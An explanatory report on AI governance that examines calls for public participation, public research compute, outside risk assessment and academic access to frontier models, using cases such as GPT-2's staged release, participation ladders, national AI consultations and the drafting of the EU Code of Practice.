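# Public participation in AI governance and academic access to frontier AI models

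## What are the four recommendations, and what problem do they answer?

Since about 2020, policy papers on large AI models have repeated four recommendations: give civil society and the public a part in governing AI, fund large-scale model research with public money, include people from outside the company in assessing its models' risks, and open corporate models to university researchers. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions, charities and professional bodies. All four answer the complaint that a handful of companies build the most capable models, know the most about them and decide nearly everything about them.

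### Who builds the models, and what outsiders see

A model of this kind is a neural network, which is software whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text and other data while a computer adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so the group changes every few months. In May 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. Their makers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have all released stronger models since.

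Few companies make frontier models, mainly because of the cost. Training takes compute, meaning processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. In about 2012, a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the larger models of its day, on a desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, cost an estimated several million. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Anthropic staff, explained why companies were willing to buy so much compute. When a developer increases compute, data and parameters together, the model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. A company can therefore estimate what a bigger model will gain before paying for it, which makes the project look more like engineering than speculative research.

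Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Universities made one on their own and five more jointly with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. The research group Epoch AI picks the models on that list by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but a different selection seems unlikely to close a gap of 87 to one.

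Companies release these models in two main ways. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. The owner of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, alter and inspect it. The weights alone don't reveal how the developer trained the model, though. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 models of 2025 without the training code, and only four with code under an open-source licence.

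Most people use a closed model through a chat product, which combines the model with an interface, safety filters and other software. A programming interface, or API, lets a researcher's own program send thousands of requests and collect the outputs. This reveals more than a chat window does, but much stays hidden. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers and found that researchers could sample outputs and often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Researchers often could not access the base model, the version that exists before the company turns it into a product, or examine the filters separately. The leading developers gave no access to training data, and none of the six shared information about how people used their models. Most were also unclear about which version of a model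 was answering, so researchers could not be sure they were repeating another team's experiment.

Disclosure has got worse since 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they reveal, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index.

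The people who build frontier models also hold most of the information about them and make most of the decisions about when to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. An outsider who doubts a safety claim can test only what the company makes available and must take the rest on trust.

The people who build these models also have large gaps in their knowledge of them, which is probably the best argument for letting others examine them. Scaling laws predict average performance well but particular abilities badly. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of three-digit addition, where versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. They had the impression that such jumps happen on a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

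They also ran an experiment on a task they thought no language model should perform. They gave models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked which would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for defendants. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For COMPAS the ratio was 1.92. Nobody had designed the model to predict reoffending. A company that doesn't think to test for such an ability won't find it, and a researcher who has only small models may not find it either.

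### GPT-2 and the start of controlled access

AI researchers used to share their trained models routinely. OpenAI broke with this custom on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to release it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and withheld the dataset and training code. OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but it hoped to gain time.

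*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among language researchers, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity.

In May 2019 OpenAI named its method "staged release". It would publish larger and larger versions, pausing between them so that people could examine each one and measure its effects. It would also share the unreleased versions with partners it chose in AI and security. That month it published a model with 345 million parameters and gave partners the two larger ones. By November it had released all four sizes, which took nine months, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper also describes a case where the method failed. In 2022 Stability AI began by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and someone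 leaked the weights 12 days later.

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full, but it published no weights for GPT-3 and let a limited group use the model through an API. OpenAI kept the role it had taken on in the 2019 experiment, choosing who gets a capable model, when, and in what form. In June 2026, during a dispute over who could use Anthropic's Mythos models, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treated the new restrictions as consolidating what OpenAI had begun with GPT-2.

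### Where the recommendations came from

The call for public money came before the other three recommendations had taken shape. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who directed the Stanford institute, proposed a US "National Research Cloud" in late 2019, according to Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource*. In March 2020 they argued in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020) that advanced AI research needs compute and large datasets, and that academics were short of both. Google had just used nearly $1.5 million worth of computing to train a single chatbot, Meena. If you are a researcher at a college in a state like Kansas, Etchemendy says in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), "there's no way for you to do this research now".

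Stanford had gathered support from the leaders of 22 universities for a joint letter to the President and Congress, but held it back when the pandemic arrived. In the letter, which appears in Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud*, the signatories asked for free or heavily discounted hardware and software for academic and public-interest researchers, expert staff to help them use it, and more government data. A task force would write the detailed plan within six months. The government could house the machines in national laboratories, buy capacity from commercial cloud companies, or do both. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li estimated the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years.

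By June 2020, Congress had a bill before it to have experts plan a national AI research cloud, and Amazon's cloud division, Google and Mozilla backed the bill (VentureBeat, *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress*, 2020). Amazon and Google both sell cloud computing, so one version of the plan would have made them suppliers.

At this stage the argument was about American competitiveness and who gets to do AI research. The Stanford proposal did not require companies to show anyone their models, and the public appeared in it mainly as beneficiaries.

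*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) made the agenda much wider in August 2021. More than a hundred people at Stanford wrote it, and they introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that others can adapt to many tasks. They asked of these models, "who will determine this future?" They worried partly about incentives. They granted that competition pushes companies to make models accurate, reliable and safe, but argued that it gives companies little reason to serve people who can't pay or to account for harm to others, such as lost jobs or a degraded supply of public information. They wanted government to build computing infrastructure for academics, following the example of the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider.

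Ganguli and colleagues made the same comparison using costs. The collider had cost about $5 billion, and training a frontier model in 2022 cost between $1 million and $10 million.

On risk assessment, Bommasani and colleagues built on OpenAI's staged release but wanted to change who chooses the early testers. A company that picks its own can be accused of favouritism, and testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. The group therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who gets in early. Ganguli and colleagues put more weight on what developers could do themselves. They recommended red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave before release, and prizes for outsiders who find repeatable ways of breaking it. They also wanted governments to support independent auditing.

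Earlier work was less consistent in supporting the recommendation to open corporate models. Bommasani and colleagues asked for it fairly directly. They wanted auditors to have open access through an API, to be able to see training data, and to get gradients, which show how changes inside a model would alter its output. Ganguli and colleagues observed that academics could usually reach the larger models only through a potentially expensive "company-controlled API". They proposed public computing infrastructure on which a larger scientific community could analyse such models, but did not propose requiring Anthropic, where they worked, or its competitors to open their own.

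On public participation, the company authors went further than the academics. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to communicate with civil society organisations and citizens, and hoped for "broader dialogue" about adopting the models. They also said that the public should decide democratically which sensitive uses require legal standards, likely including hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that a company could reserve board seats for representatives of civil society or academia, or accept an oversight body that could publicly censure it. Board seats would give these representatives votes, whereas a company can ignore what it hears in dialogue. The paper leaves open who would choose the representatives and how many votes they would need to matter.

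### Using a model and studying it

The four recommendations depend on one another. Outsiders cannot assess a model's risks without access to it. To use that access, universities need researchers and compute for their experiments, and somebody has to pay for both. Members of the public and the groups that represent them need information to participate usefully in decisions about a model, and some of it has to come from people other than the company that wants to sell the model. A problem in one of these areas therefore causes problems in the others. Hurel and colleagues describe this in outside testing, where developers restrict access because they fear theft or misuse, and evaluators then lack the information to do their job properly.

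"Access" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Access to use lets researchers employ a model as a tool for other work, as when a historian has it transcribe letters or a chemist has it write analysis code. Access to study gives researchers what they need to investigate the model itself, which can range from its outputs alone to its weights, training data and internal documents, depending on the question.

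A political scientist who wants to know whether a closed model favours one party can put ten thousand questions to it through an API and count the answers. The count is a real finding, but it doesn't explain the cause of any slant. The slant might come from the training data, the company's later adjustments, or a filter between the model and the user, and the outputs may look the same in each case. If the company replaces the model halfway through the study, nobody can check the count. The researcher could examine an open-weight model more closely, but the findings might not hold for a larger model, as the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic suggests. Some developers were already offering researchers subsidised API access in 2024, but the subsidies only pay for more questions and don't give researchers access to the training data or filters.

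## Why should the public have a say in governing AI, and what counts as having one?

Almost nobody opposes public participation in principle. Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, compared it to eating spinach, which is good for you, so nobody is against it. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and had noticed that support faded when poor people took participation to mean a share of power.

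People use the term "public participation" loosely for any arrangement that gives people outside government and the developer a part in a decision, from receiving information to making the decision themselves. A company that publishes a leaflet and a city that gives its residents a veto can both claim to have it.

### The arguments for participation

Supporters of public participation make four main arguments. The first is the moral argument that affected people have a right to take part. The others are that participation uncovers harms, balances lobbying and builds trust. These three rest on predictions, which evidence could refute.

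The moral argument has two premises: people have a right to be involved in decisions that affect them, and decisions about AI affect many people who currently have no part in making them. It concludes that those people should have a part. The first premise tops the core values of the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2, 2019), a professional body for people who run consultations. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI in city planning, strengthens this premise by pointing out that residents often can't opt out of public services that use AI. No survey could refute the first premise, because it concerns what people are owed. The second is factual and easy to support for software that ranks job applicants.

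The argument does not settle how large a part people should have, or whether elections already give it to them. Arnstein's opponents had raised the second point, with Daniel Moynihan arguing that city councils already represented the community. Arnstein answered with Adam Walinsky's description of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York neighbourhood of 450,000 people with one high school, which got its first member of Congress in 1968, after a lawsuit. Her answer is good for a minority that the electoral system overlooks, but weaker for the public as a whole. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues favour participation in AI but hold that elected institutions should settle some questions, such as how the state uses force to apply the law.

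The argument from knowledge is that developers test for the harms they think of, but the people affected by AI systems encounter others, so asking them should reveal harms that developers missed. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) applies this argument to systems already in use, whose operators can't fully understand how they behave without hearing from people who have dealt with them.

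In Arnstein's example from Denver, planners saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of consumer education.

You could test this argument on an AI system by comparing what affected people report with what the developer had already found. If they kept reporting nothing new, the argument would fail for that system. Even when the argument succeeds, it only supports asking people what they know, which a company can do through user research while keeping every decision for itself. Birhane and colleagues describe large American corporations doing much the same in the 1970s and 1980s. The corporations involved office workers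 in designing office technology to get better products at lower cost, but the workers gained little power.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, argue that officials struggle to understand AI and so rely on advice from people who have developed it or invested in it, many of whom have an interest in how governments regulate it. If that is right, organised outside groups with their own expertise and different interests should make the advice less one-sided. *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, describes a possible example. In November 2023 Amnesty International and AI Forensics, which investigates algorithms, published findings on how TikTok's recommendations might affect teenagers' health. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok three months later. The timing fits the argument, though the Commission might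 have acted anyway.

The argument from trust is that people will more readily accept rules they helped make. In a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, which Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as the public's own judgement that someone holds power rightfully. It argues that participation helps provided that the representation is credible, ordinary people can follow the reasons, and the review "has teeth".

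If those conditions fail, participation could make trust worse. A 1968 federal study of Model Cities, which Arnstein summarises, found that residents were extremely suspicious of the new programme because of how local officials had treated them before. Trust is also an odd goal in itself, since an agency could win it with a well-publicised exercise that changed nothing.

### Two scales for grading participation

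Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the result. She called the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, "nonparticipation". In manipulation, officials put people on rubber-stamp committees to win their support. In therapy, they treat the participants as the problem. Her example of therapy was a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. He complained to the local anti-poverty agency, and its board invited him to childcare classes.

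The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens receive information on the first, give opinions on the second, and get a few seats or an advisory role on the third, but somebody else keeps the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. In a partnership, the two sides negotiate rules that neither can change alone. With delegated power, citizens hold most of the votes or a veto, and with citizen control they run the programme.

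Two examples show the difference between the middle and the top. In New Haven, officials called 300 residents together, told them that the meeting was "participation in planning", and asked for a show of hands on whether they wanted a health clinic. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to campaign against the city's application for federal money. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff and expenses, and the right to hold back any plan until the city had settled its differences with them.

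The Philadelphia residents held five of eleven seats, so the other six members could outvote them by voting together, and much of the residents' power came from being able to block decisions. Even so, federal law left the final decision with the city council. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, residents had forced the city to negotiate.

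Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. Researchers still use the ladder, and most participatory work on AI ranks low on it. *The Right to AI* (2025) puts the users of AI systems at informing or consultation "at best".

Public agencies tend to use IAP2's spectrum, a scale with five levels, each of which comes with a promise to the public. The table applies the levels to an invented case of a labour agency writing a rule for software that screens job applicants.

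| Level | Promise to the public | What the agency does about its hiring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | "We will keep you informed." | Explains the rule in plain language and tells applicants how to complain |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the comments influenced the decision | Publishes a draft, takes comments for 60 days, then lists what it changed and why |
| Involve | To make sure the options directly reflect people's concerns, and report back | Meets applicants, unions, disability groups and employers from the start and at each later stage, then writes the rule itself |
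| Collaborate | To seek advice on solutions and follow it "to the maximum extent possible" | Has a joint group draft the options and recommend one, then adopts as much of it as it can |
| Empower | "We will implement what you decide." | Puts the rule to a binding vote and enforces the result |

Arnstein and IAP2 disagree about consultation. Arnstein thought consultation on its own was a sham, because it guarantees nothing. IAP2 considers any level legitimate if it suits the goals, the time available and how much people care about the decision. This is reasonable for a minor change to a form, but it also lets an agency that never intended to share power call its consultation legitimate. Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* warns that the five levels describe participation only at its best and leave out what happens when an agency breaks its promise.

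The names can also mislead. *Spectrum of engagement*, a U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service guide for its own staff, says that the agency still makes the final decision when it "collaborates." Unless outsiders can block that decision, Arnstein would probably call this placation, not the partnership that the word suggests. The guide also says that informing people gives them no opportunity to participate, and that "empower" is often unavailable because US agencies generally may not hand over their authority to decide. A US agency might therefore need a new law before it could promise to carry out whatever the public chose.

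Both scales grade the role people have rather than measuring their influence directly, and a role can matter more or less than its grade suggests. An agency that only consults may rewrite its hiring rule after one persuasive comment, while a joint group may spend a year on a recommendation the agency finds it cannot adopt. Judging whether people had influence means comparing the decision with what the agency would otherwise have done, which outsiders can rarely see.

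### Who takes part, and whom they represent

The scales also give little information about who fills the role. Three kinds of people usually do, and their claims to speak for others can be very different.

Individual commenters choose to take part and represent only themselves. Aaronson and Moreno observe that the few who answer government calls for comment tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice. A thousand comments against the hiring rule would therefore not show that most people oppose it. A single comment can still be valuable, even if the person who wrote it isn't typical. For example, a rejected applicant might show that the software penalises gaps in employment caused by illness.

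Organised civil society can claim more, but how much depends on the organisation. A union whose members elect its leaders can speak for those members. A rights group funded by donations can offer expertise and a record of defending certain interests, but the people it defends haven't chosen it and usually can't dismiss it.

Officials sometimes let organisations stand in for people who are absent. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied the records of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software that a Pennsylvania county uses to score families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county said that community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The outside participants listed in its records were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no affected family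 listed as a participant in any document. Some families may have attended unrecorded, but in that case the records include nothing they said.

Citizens chosen by lot can claim to resemble the population, at least in the characteristics the organisers select for, such as age, sex and education. After hearing evidence, they can report what a cross-section of the public concluded, which neither commenters nor advocates can do. But nobody voted for them, and the groups are small. In a simple random draw of 60 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 45% chance of getting at least one seat.

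Who should take part therefore depends on the reason for involving the public. If the agency wants to know what its hiring rule would miss, it should find people whom hiring software has rejected. If it wants to balance lobbying by software vendors, it needs organisations whose staff can keep taking part through years of drafting. A panel chosen by lot is better for learning what risks the public would accept.

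### The objections

Most people do not know how AI systems work, and *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), a study of people's agency over AI, accepts that this makes informed participation harder. Mushkani replies that residents should have power over the goals, limits and acceptable risks that experts work within, but don't need to set technical parameters.

This is mostly convincing, but goals and techniques are hard to separate. Suppose the hiring rule requires software to be "fair". Someone has to decide whether that means equal acceptance rates between groups or equal error rates. That choice is both mathematical and political. People can choose sensibly if someone explains the consequences, preferably someone the agency didn't pick. Arnstein thought partnerships worked best when citizens had the money to hire and fire their own technicians and lawyers. New Haven's residents eventually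 got this when $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant went to a neighbourhood corporation for its own staff and consultants.

Ordinary teaching about AI won't prepare people to help govern it. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four teaching frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They concluded that all four train people to use AI carefully but give no substantial attention to taking part in its governance.

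Critics also object that participation is slow and expensive. Mushkani answers that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, that they can scale the effort to the risk, and that harmful systems cost money too. These replies are more convincing for a city buying software it will use for ten years than for frontier models, because a panel that deliberates for six months about one model may report after its replacement has arrived. The public could still decide questions that outlast a model, such as which uses need a human decision or what evidence of safety a company must produce. AI might also save some time. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes using it to make information easier to reach, but not to shortcut the deliberation itself. It is worth giving people several weekends to deliberate if they need that long to change their minds.

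Some evidence supports the complaint that advocates are unrepresentative. Renaissance Numérique analysed 130 organisations in a Stanford database that work on "safe" or "responsible" AI, and found that Google, Microsoft and IBM were among their most common funders. This doesn't prove that the companies control these groups, but it weakens the argument that the groups balance industry. Advocates also disagree about what the public interest is. Renaissance Numérique argues that groups focused on long-term risks draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination, but those groups would presumably say that they are defending the public too.

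An advocate could fairly reply that the software vendor's lobbyist doesn't speak for everyone either. Officials can hear both if they know who pays each of them. More than 40 civil society representatives and academics asked for related reforms before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, in an open letter published as Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*. They wanted an open process for choosing which groups officials invite, and dedicated funding so that poorer groups could take part.

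Wider participation risks letting the loudest people dominate. Birhane and colleagues note that invitations typically miss the very worst-off, including people with low literacy, little free time or no useful contacts. The 1968 study of Model Cities found that participants mostly came from the upwardly mobile working class. Mushkani proposes recruiting underrepresented groups, paying participants, rotating them, publishing the decision rules and using independent facilitators. These measures should broaden the range of people who attend and get to speak, but they do less to change who sets the agenda. People at a well-run meeting on how to use hiring software may never get to discuss whether to use it.

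The most damaging objection is that institutions use participation as cover. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, called this "participation-washing". They pointed out that millions of people already participate in AI, often without consent or pay, by labelling images or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They wanted companies to treat this as work, design each consultation for its setting, and speak of justice only where they form genuine, long-term partnerships. They doubted that companies would do so readily, because a technology company profits by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, while participation costs money in each new place.

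Birhane and colleagues trace the problem to the British Empire, which ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. They also describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand avoided being used. In 2018 the speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition, and then refused to let companies have the data. Like the residents of Philadelphia, they could withhold something the other side wanted, which someone commenting on a frontier model usually can't do.

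Pandey and Saxena restated the objection in October 2026, after reading 22 documents from Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. They argue that institutions record participation in forms they can process, such as attendance figures and coded feedback, and lose the demand that would constrain them most, that they not use the system at all. Detroit police bought facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval. At a hearing in 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities banned it. The council renewed the contract, and one member explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

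Pandey and Saxena read this as a structural criticism being treated as just one preference among others. Elected politicians might instead have heard the argument and disagreed with it. Having influence can't mean always winning, and the record of a lost vote doesn't show which of the two happened. A duty to respond, which the open letter also demanded, would help because a council that must answer an objection in writing can't easily pretend nobody raised it.

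Oakland went further and put participation into law. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena call this a partial escape, but add that the trap has only moved, from whether officials acknowledge opposition to whether they obey the law. If even a success counts as the trap in a new place, it is hard to see what would refute their theory. The practical difficulty they found in Oakland is more persuasive. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to get information out of city departments, and a campaign group went to court alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested.

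## What happens when governments consult the public on AI?

Most public consultations on AI give people a much smaller role than Oakland's commission, which has a place in city law. A government publishes a document, takes written comments until a deadline, and then writes the policy itself. It is often hard to tell whether the comments affected the policy, partly because some governments, including Canada's, keep them private.

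### Three national consultations

Aaronson and Moreno picked three governments that publish comments: Australia, Colombia and the United States. For each, they asked how and when the government approached the public, what material it gave people beforehand, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies.

Australia's industry department consulted the public on a discussion paper about responsible AI. Colombia's science ministry sought comments on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically and sustainably. In the US, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about open-weight models for a report it was preparing for the White House.

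| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comments | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Submissions per million inhabitants | 19 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 74% |
| Non-profit groups | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| Next official document | Interim response, after five months | Final roadmap, after six days | Final report, after about four months |

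The rates are based on populations of about 27 million, 53 million and 340 million. Australia received about twenty times as many submissions per person as the US, but still only one for every 53,000 people.

Australia made more effort than the United States or Colombia. It took comments for nine weeks and held twelve town halls and roundtables with 549 participants, though Aaronson and Moreno could not find out who they were. The US agency relied mainly on an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. It asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened, didn't attach it to the call for comments, and announced the call on social media only five days before the deadline. One respondent complained that the document was hard to find.

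Effort may not explain the whole gap. During Australia's consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more eager to comment on AI.

Their figures on who replied to Australia's consultation differ between the table and the text of their paper. The table lists 30 trade associations (6.7%), five government bodies (1.3%) and 47 anonymous individuals, while the text gives 14.3%, 2.69% and 81. The table is more believable because its counts add up to the 447 submissions that Australia published, whereas the percentages in the text add up to more than 105%. The text's figure of 81 anonymous individuals is also the same as the American figure, so it is probably a copying error. The table does have a small error, since five of 447 is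 1.1%, not 1.3%.

The Colombian figures aren't really comparable with the others because the ministry asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor who replied as a private citizen counts as academia. This is presumably why the breakdown lists only one "individual". Even so, the respondents were far from representative of Colombia, since 42 of the 73 were academics and three came from civil society organisations.

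The three governments also treated the comments differently. Australia's interim response summarised the submissions and matched concerns to actions. For example, after some submissions called for specialised oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards and promised to look into a permanent one. The government responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual, among others.

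In its final roadmap, Colombia's ministry credited citizens with improving the document, but it had kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes. When Aaronson and Moreno asked about this in 2025, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. That may well be true, since six days is enough time to read 73 comments, but the public could not tell which comments the ministry had used.

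NTIA said in its report that it had sought comments but did not show what effect they had. Six days before the comment period closed, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns", but he gave no details.

Using an expanded version of the IAP2 spectrum, Aaronson and Moreno judged that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was "responsive". That seems harsh on Australia, which at least reported what people wanted and what it would do about it. They doubt whether the comments changed policy, and an interim response can't show whether they did, since the government might have appointed an expert group anyway.

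They recommend advertising consultations widely, explaining the subject in plain language or videos, holding regular online town halls, helping underrepresented groups take part, and showing people how officials responded. Most of these measures would bring in more comments, but only the last deals with what officials do with them. A much larger American consultation suggests that dealing with comments is harder than attracting them.

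### Ten thousand comments on the US AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in a new AI Action Plan. By the 15 March deadline it had received 10,068 relevant responses, according to NITRD, the federal research coordination office that helped run the consultation. That is about 30 per million inhabitants, thirty times the rate for NTIA's consultation a year earlier. The White House (2025) published the responses in April and said they reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

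Organisations sent about 755 of the responses, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Individuals must therefore have sent most of the other 9,300.

The officials had decided the plan's purpose before they consulted the public. In their call for comments, they described it as a way to sustain and enhance America's AI "dominance" and to spare private companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. People who wanted stricter rules for AI companies could say so, but they would be arguing against the plan's stated purpose.

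This premise suited much of the industry. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) studied submissions from companies, universities and civil society before the plan came out. It found that the private sector broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, though companies disagreed on many other issues. Civil society groups emphasised trust, accountability and reducing risks.

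The evidence about whose wishes the final plan matched is thin. IAPP compared the plan only with the organisations' submissions, which made up less than a tenth of the total. PulseAugur's *AI Action Plan favors private sector over individual concerns, study finds*, a brief automated digest of an academic paper, reports that individuals worried about AI's effects on daily life, while the plan mainly reflected private-sector priorities. The digest gives no figures.

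Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that companies' comments persuaded anyone. The President had set the priorities in January, before the comments arrived, so companies could have got what they wanted without commenting. A better test would be to look for specific proposals in the plan that officials had not already announced, and check who had suggested them. This should now be possible, because the think tank Institute for Progress used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 submissions and put them in a searchable database.

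### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union let participants comment on successive drafts of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to lead the drafting from September 2024. The Code describes measures, including model evaluations, that companies providing general-purpose models can take to show that they comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary.

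DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, model developers, safety experts, civil society organisations and officials from member states. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), one round in late 2024 drew almost 430 submissions, which helped shape the text. The repeated rounds gave outsiders several chances to see what the drafters had done with their suggestions, unlike a single call for comments.

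The most detailed account of who had influence comes from two critics, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Their joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they were looking for problems, but they name many of their sources and describe the procedure in detail.

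In their account, the AI Office, the part of the Commission running the process, approved nearly 400 organisations. It invited the companies that build general-purpose models to separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Nearly half of those companies were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said the AI Office never gave them the minutes it had promised.

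Those organisations joined working-group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool, where others voted on them, and officials normally took the top ten. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Some had to apply to speak about a document before the AI Office had sent it to them. The AI Office had not given Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council a list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

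Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop and got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model providers could attend. The Commission could have made a better case by defending the workshops. Model providers know which measures are technically feasible, and a voluntary code that none of them signs would achieve little. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act hadn't obliged the Commission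 to include civil society.

In January 2025, Google also complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Providers were outnumbered, with roughly thirty of them to 350 other organisations. But they spoke regularly with the people writing the Code, while most of the other organisations competed to have a question read out.

The clearest sign of influence is what changed between the second and third drafts. The second draft required companies to assess "systemic" risks, such as a loss of human oversight, but let them choose whether to consider a separate list of additional risks. Google and Microsoft each wrote to governments, using identical wording, to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there. The third draft also softened the copyright rules, asking companies to make "reasonable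 efforts" to obtain information instead of carrying out checks on datasets they got from others.

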